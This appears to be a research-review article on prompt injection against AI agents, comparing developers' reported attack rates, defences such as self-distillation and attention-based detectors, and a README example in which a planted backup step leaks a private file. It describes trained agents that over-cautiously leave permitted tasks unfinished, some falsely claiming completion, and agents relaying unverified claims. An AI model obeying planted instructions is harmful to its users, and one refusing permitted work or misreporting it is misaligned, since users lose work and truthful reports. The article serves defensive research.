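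Most developers publish less than Anthropic. VentureBeat surveyed what four developers had published by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported on four settings, while OpenAI reported on one, using attacks it already knew. Google published no rate for planted instructions. Meta's figures measured a set of safeguards, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The figures can't be compared across developers, so whether Google's models are as uneven as Anthropic's is unknown.

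### Whether more capable models are easier to turn

*Silent Egress*, a study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, argues that models that follow instructions better are easier to turn against their users. A capable agent understands the planted instruction, can carry it out and doesn't lose track halfway. Consistent with this, larger versions of Qwen3 followed an embedded instruction more often in *Self-Study Reconsidered*. But *Silent Egress* itself tested only one small model, so it could not compare more capable models with less capable ones.

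*The Framing Gap* reports the opposite pattern, with attack success rates falling from 19.5% to 10.0% to 0.0% as model capability increased. These rates depend on how the planted text was worded, so the most capable model might still follow other versions. In the informal forum test, rewriting a suspicious request as a routine one roughly doubled the share of models that leaked the key.

The system cards support neither argument as a general rule. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, and Opus 5 was harder to hijack in all three settings, which fits *The Framing Gap*. But Anthropic ranks recent Opus and Mythos models above Sonnet 5 in capability, and Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in the browser. OpenAI's results are no more consistent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the company's test of known attacks, lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.998.

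The most useful comparison is between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic rates as similar on many tests of ability. Browser attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. General capability can't explain that difference, and the obvious candidate is the training each model received.

Greater capability probably has opposing effects on safety. It makes an agent better at completing an attacker's task once it has decided to, and it may also make the agent better at noticing that the task didn't come from its user. Weak models can look safe because they try to carry out the attacker's task but fail to finish it. *Silent Egress* is therefore right that capability makes obedience more dangerous, but it doesn't follow that more capable agents are more likely to obey.

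Training seems to determine which effect is stronger. Some capable open models did especially badly in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, as one would expect if their developers had put more work into ability than into resistance to attacks. Deployers can't assume that an intelligent model will recognize an attack.

### What agents meet on the open web

Every rate so far applies only when someone has planted text for the agent to find. Google and the security company Forcepoint looked for such text on the open web in scans from April 2026. These scans measure exposure, the first factor in the product above, and laboratory tests roughly measure the other two, so estimating how often agents go wrong requires both.

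Suppose one page in 100,000 contains a planted instruction and an agent obeys 1% of those it reads. It would then obey one for every ten million pages it reads. A web scan could help estimate how common planted instructions are, but a crawler treats all pages alike, while agents spend much of their time on search results, popular repositories and the user's inbox. Attackers have good reason to plant instructions in those places. A web scan also can't reach email or private documents.

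A scan also doesn't show whether a planted instruction would work, since it counts both an old joke addressed to chatbots and a carefully tested attack as planted text. The most worrying cases are the hardest to count, because a scanner mistakes a false account number or a backup step in a README for ordinary content for the same reason an agent does.

### Differences that the system cards leave out

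Anthropic's four settings (tool use, coding, graphical interfaces and browsers) differ in what the agent reads and does. Deployments also differ in ways the tests hardly cover, such as the length of the task. An agent that has worked for hours has a long context, most of which it produced or fetched itself, and this might make a planted instruction easier or harder to spot. Rashidi's experiment with later tool results had too few trials to show which.

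Many agents also save notes to memory and read them again in later sessions. If an agent copies a planted claim into its notes, it will later read the claim in its own words, without the web page that would have made it suspicious. Resistance to planted text in tool output may not carry over to stored memory, since Yu and colleagues' edits transferred poorly between the two.

Messages from other agents may be the most pressing gap, because companies increasingly have one agent direct several others. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to check a draft of the card's section on alignment against internal records. The review faulted the draft for leaving out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 sometimes passed those agents' claims on to the user without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly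 reasonable and plans to study such settings.

The problem there is that the agent trusts false information, and tests of planted instructions would miss this even if they covered several agents. An agent that relays a false claim or pays an invoice to an altered account hasn't followed a planted instruction, and none of the rates in these cards covers that kind of mistake.

Researchers could fill several of these gaps with one experiment. They would deliver the same planted instruction and the same false claim through a web page, a saved note and another agent's message, after five, fifty and five hundred earlier steps. They would count only the runs in which the agent read the text, and report the results for each combination separately.

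## Can an agent resist planted instructions and stay useful?

An agent could resist every planted instruction by ignoring all instructions in tool output, but it would then fail at much of the work people give it. Kao and colleagues think this trade-off is inherent because a planted step looks like the legitimate steps around it, so a useful agent will obey some planted instructions. Other researchers think an agent can learn which instructions serve its user, and that cruder kinds of training have made the trade-off look worse than it is.

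### Instructions an agent needs

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to follow instructions that its user didn't give. If a user asks the agent to change a password, the site may email a code with an instruction to enter it. A setup guide consists almost entirely of instructions, and an error message often includes the fix. When a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a document, the document contains nearly all of what she is asking for.

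Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 such tasks for *AgentDyn*, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. In each one, the agent has to revise its plan as it works and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions loses little on that benchmark.

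On the new tasks, GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%, and a fixed attack with one try per case succeeded 38% of the time. ProtectAI, a filter that often mistakes helpful instructions for attacks, cut the attack success rate to under 1%, but the agent then completed no tasks, even when it wasn't under attack. With CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any tool output, task completion and attack success were both zero for all four models tested. Both defences are safeguards around the model, but a model that applied the same distrust itself would presumably be just as useless.

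Meta SecAlign, the only defence in the comparison that retrains the model, did much better. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. However, the Llama model it was built from completed only 10% of them, and training against attacks can hardly explain an improvement that large.

### Agents that stop one step short

Training can also give the model itself a milder form of this distrust. *RAISED*, from October 2026, describes agents that read a tool's guidance correctly, report it to the user and then don't act on it. The table shows four cases for Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, after supervised training against planted instructions. None of the cases involved an attack, and the model completed all four tasks before that training.

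| The user's request | The guidance in the tool output | What the trained agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Change the account password | Use the code in the inbox | Claimed to have finished without reading the code |
| Follow the instructions in a file | Adjust a standing order | Repeated the instruction to the user and changed nothing |
| Open a course for enrolment | Publish the syllabus first | Asked the user to publish it |
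| Import some reservations | Retry with a newer format | Told the user to retry |

The researchers give eleven such cases across two models. Supervised training left the task unfinished in all eleven, and SecAlign++, a newer version of Meta's method, left it unfinished in six. The researchers picked cases in which the original model succeeded and at least one trained model failed, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. Over-caution can also be hard to notice, because in six of the eleven cases the agent with supervised training claimed to have done what the user asked.

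Some recent commercial models also disregard tool output, though the reason is unclear. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse them. Three agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, usually accepted the refusal, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while telling them in the prompt that they could decline raised it to 17.3%. These two models may have learned to discount tool output, but a strong habit of answering is at least as likely, since they still answered most of the questions when the prompt allowed them to decline.

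### How self-distillation works

*RAISED* attributes the unfinished tasks to unbalanced training. Earlier methods constantly train a model not to follow instructions in tool output and rarely reward it for following good ones. The model can therefore do well in training by ignoring all of them, a shortcut much like the blanket refusals that Guo and colleagues tried to prevent in hierarchy training.

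The proposed remedy is self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model teaches another copy. It works in four steps:

1. The frozen model writes a small simulated task, with a set of records, three to six tools, a user's request and a program that checks the outcome. In many of these tasks, the agent only discovers a necessary step from a tool. For example, a failed action may return the name of the correct record.
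2. The frozen model attempts the task with no attack present. The researchers keep 10,000 successful runs and record the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token.
3. In a separate call, the frozen model writes a planted instruction and chooses where to put it in one of the tool results.
4. The other copy reads the same runs, with planted text in about half of them. Training adjusts this copy until its probabilities match the recorded ones.

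Some of the legitimate guidance is deliberately worded like an attack, so the copy in training can't just learn to distrust an official tone.

For the *i*-th token, let *q*ᵢ be the recorded probabilities and let *h*′ᵢ be the preceding text, with or without the planted instruction. If *p* gives the probabilities of the copy in training, the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*′ᵢ)), where *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)].

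The second sum runs over the possible next tokens *v*, and *D* is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The target is the same whether or not the planted text is present, so the copy learns to act as if it had never read that text. The rest of the tool result still affects the copy's output as usual.

Supervised training instead teaches the model to reproduce one correct response, and SecAlign++ teaches it to prefer one response to another. Neither requires the model to keep its old behaviour when there is no attack. On 500 harmless questions, the average *D* between the original and trained models was 0.044 after supervised training, 0.029 after preference training and 0.001 after self-distillation.

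### What the training costs

The researchers tested three open models. The table shows utility on tasks without an attack. The attacks are fixed texts, with one try per case.

| Model and training | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
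| Gemma-4-12B, self-distillation | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, original | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, self-distillation | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 88.7% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, self-distillation | 87.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

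The Gemma results are good evidence that resisting planted instructions doesn't have to make an agent much less useful. After self-distillation, the model completed about one fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and attacks that had succeeded 39.5% of the time almost stopped working. The share of users' tasks it completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. PIPETTE's agent also kept its utility. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, training reduced the attack success rate against Nemotron from 26.7% to 3.5%, while attacks on the other two models hardly ever succeeded even before training.

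The older method, SecAlign++, made Gemma much less useful on AgentDyn, where the tasks depend on outside guidance. The modified Gemma did about as well as the original or better on five other benchmarks of tool use without attacks, so ordinary tests of tool use can miss this kind of over-caution. But SecAlign++ made Nemotron only slightly less useful and didn't reduce Qwen's usefulness at all.

A simple prompt did nearly as well as self-distillation on Qwen. The researchers marked where each tool result began and ended, and told the model not to follow any instructions inside the marks. The attack success rate fell to 0.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn. Read literally, the prompt also banned following the guidance in tool results that AgentDyn tasks require. Qwen apparently didn't read it that way, since utility on AgentDyn rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, or four more tasks out of 60. The same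 prompt did not protect Gemma, so this ability varies between models.

The training method probably did more to preserve Gemma's utility than the tasks designed around guidance from tools. When the researchers used the same public tool-use data for every method, the model completed 17.5% of the AgentDyn tasks after supervised training, 48.6% after preference training and 55.5% after self-distillation. Self-distillation on the model's own simulated tasks raised this to 60.0% when those tasks were designed around guidance from tools and to 56.7% when they were not, a difference of two tasks out of 60.

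These results come only from fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The researchers also tried an adaptive attacker, PISmith, but in most settings it never had a first success to learn from, so they rightly don't count its failure as evidence of resistance.

The training data is also limited in the kinds of attack it contains. The model that wrote the planted text could see the tool result but not the user's request, so it could not deliberately disguise an attack as a step in the user's task. Self-distillation also passes on the original model's mistakes. If the original would install a misspelled package because a README listed it, the trained model learns to do the same.

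### Instructions that fit the task

Dividing all text into instructions and data leaves no category for helpful instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool results into three categories: those with an instruction that tries to override the user's task (misaligned), those with an instruction consistent with the task (aligned), and those with no instruction. In the paper's example of an aligned instruction, a grammar checker advises a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. A detector that flags every instruction would treat this advice as an attack.

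Their own detector uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. For every pair of a token in the tool result and a token in the user's request, it collects the weights from all parts of the model. It encodes each pair's weights, averages the encodings and uses the average to assign a category. The method relies on the model drawing less on the user's request when it processes misaligned text than when it processes other text.

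Jia and colleagues tested the detector on 80 simulated agents in eight fields, using text written by GPT-4o. They trained it on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. With three small open models, it flagged about 1% of the harmless tool results and missed 2% to 3% of the hostile ones. Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, missed 70% to 100% of the hostile ones, depending on the field.

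The division into three categories accounts for only a little of the detector's improvement over other detectors. A version with two categories, hostile and harmless, had error rates of at most 4% in any field, compared with 1% for the three-category version. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the attention weights.

On another benchmark, the researchers let an attacker adjust the planted text to fool both the model and the detector. The share of attacks the detector missed rose from zero to between 5% and 8%. But the adjusted attacks succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time, down from 41% to 49%, which suggests that text written to evade the detector is less likely to fool the model.

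The hostile examples are easy, though. One tool result is supposed to list coupons for running shoes but contains a proposal for a resale scam instead, and another contains a request for what the user's neighbours have put on their wish lists. A backup step planted in a README is harder to classify. It doesn't override the installation, because the agent can do both, and whether it is consistent with the installation is what the agent has to work out. The results show that a model's attention carries information about whether a text fits the user's request, at least when the mismatch is plain, but not that the model uses this information when it decides what to do.

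### Three tests for the backup step

An agent could decide whether to follow an instruction by asking who wrote it, whether the action serves the user's request, or whether the user would approve of the consequence. The table applies each test to three instructions in the README from the installation example: an ordinary install command, the planted backup step that leaks a private file, and an instruction to download a package from an attacker's package index (the server that supplies the software).

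| Test | Ordinary install command | Planted backup step | Package from an attacker's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | Passes if the agent may follow the README | Passes, because it is in the same README | Passes, because it is in the same README |
| Does it serve the request? | Passes | Fails, unless the agent believes the README's reason | Passes |
| Would the user approve? | Passes | Fails, if the agent realises who gets the file | Fails, if the agent realises who runs the index |

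Ye and colleagues describe a strict rule, never to obey tool output, that would stop the installation altogether. A looser rule that delegates authority to the README would allow all three instructions. Asking who wrote the text still helps to tell one part of a page from another. As Li and colleagues point out, a request to log in is more trustworthy in a shop's own interface than in a customer review.

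Identifying the source correctly doesn't always protect the agent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* notes that projects often accept changes to their documentation automatically. An attacker's step can therefore sit in the maintainers' real README, and an agent that identifies the file correctly will still trust the wrong person. If the model judges the source by style, as Ye and colleagues think, the attacker may not need access to the file.

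Task Shield, a safeguard described in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), checks whether each tool call contributes to the user's task and blocks those that don't. PIPETTE trains the agent to make a similar check itself. If the user asked the agent to install software, either method should catch a bare command to copy a private file, since the installation doesn't require it.

The test is weaker when the README gives a reason, such as that the installer may need the backup to restore the user's settings. The agent often doesn't know what an unfamiliar project needs, which is why it opened the README. The test works even less well for the package from the attacker's index, because the user asked the agent to install packages. In *Setup Complete*, agents reliably caught obviously misspelled package names but missed untrusted sources almost everywhere. The paper also cites a study by Qu and colleagues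 in which openly worded attacks on well-defended coding agents never succeeded, but the same harmful code succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when it was hidden in documentation.

An agent can also seem to apply this test without doing so. Rashidi distinguishes an agent that rejects an instruction as illegitimate from one that ignores it because it doesn't fit the agent's current task. Both produce the same low attack success rate. The backup step fits the installation well, so only the first agent would have much protection against it.

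**Would the user approve of the consequence?** This test comes closest to what matters, and it catches both attacks if the agent knows the relevant facts, but often the agent doesn't. The README may describe the server as the project's own, or the harmful action may be inside a setup script the agent never opens. Unfamiliar package indexes are also common in honest projects. *Setup Complete* found the option that adds an extra index in more than 5,500 README files, so an agent that refused all unfamiliar indexes would fail many legitimate installations.

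Sometimes the agent has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Setup Complete*, an agent installed a misspelled package and, when asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, gave a full account of the checks it had skipped. A prompt about vulnerable versions raised detection of those versions from two runs in ten to all ten, but such prompts only helped with the danger they named. Detection also depended on the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. The same model caught an untrusted source in all ten runs with one harness, but in 9 of 30 runs with others. For another source, the results were reversed.

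### Who decides what the user meant

Both of the more promising tests require the agent to interpret its user, and some people will see this as a loss of control. Suppose a user tells an agent to follow a migration guide, and it skips two steps that look odd. She gave a clear instruction, and the agent replaced it with its own idea of what she ought to want. A rule about sources is at least predictable, but she can't know in advance which steps the model will treat as suspicious. Users with unusual but legitimate needs, such as a company that keeps its software on a private index, would suffer most.

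The cases in *RAISED* partly support this objection. In one, the user told the agent to change a password from start to finish without involving her further, but it stopped to ask her for the code, which it could already access. The agent disobeyed her instruction out of caution, and this didn't protect her from anything.

The reply is that any competent assistant has to judge the scope of a request. An employee told to "do whatever is on this list" won't hand over the office keys because a stranger added that to the list. An agent that follows every line of a document takes control from its user and gives it to whoever last edited the document. Either the model or a stranger has to decide whether the planted backup step runs. This reply seems right to me about harmful steps, but it doesn't justify skipping steps that are merely strange.

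How much control the user keeps depends largely on whether the agent tells her about its doubts. She can overrule it if it skips a step and tells her why, but not if it skips the step and claims to have finished. Asking before an irreversible action also leaves the decision with her, and sending a private file to an unknown server is rare enough in an installation that one question would be little trouble. In *Setup Complete*, agents raised no false warnings on a small set of clean projects, so caution about installations need not mean constant interruptions.

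Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation of routine steps, such as requesting a one-time login code by email, so they told every agent to complete its tasks without asking. This allowed automatic scoring, but it also ruled out asking when an instruction is ambiguous and the side effects could be serious, which OpenAI's written rules recommend. On such a benchmark, an agent would get no credit for asking one well-chosen question about the backup step and none about the login code.
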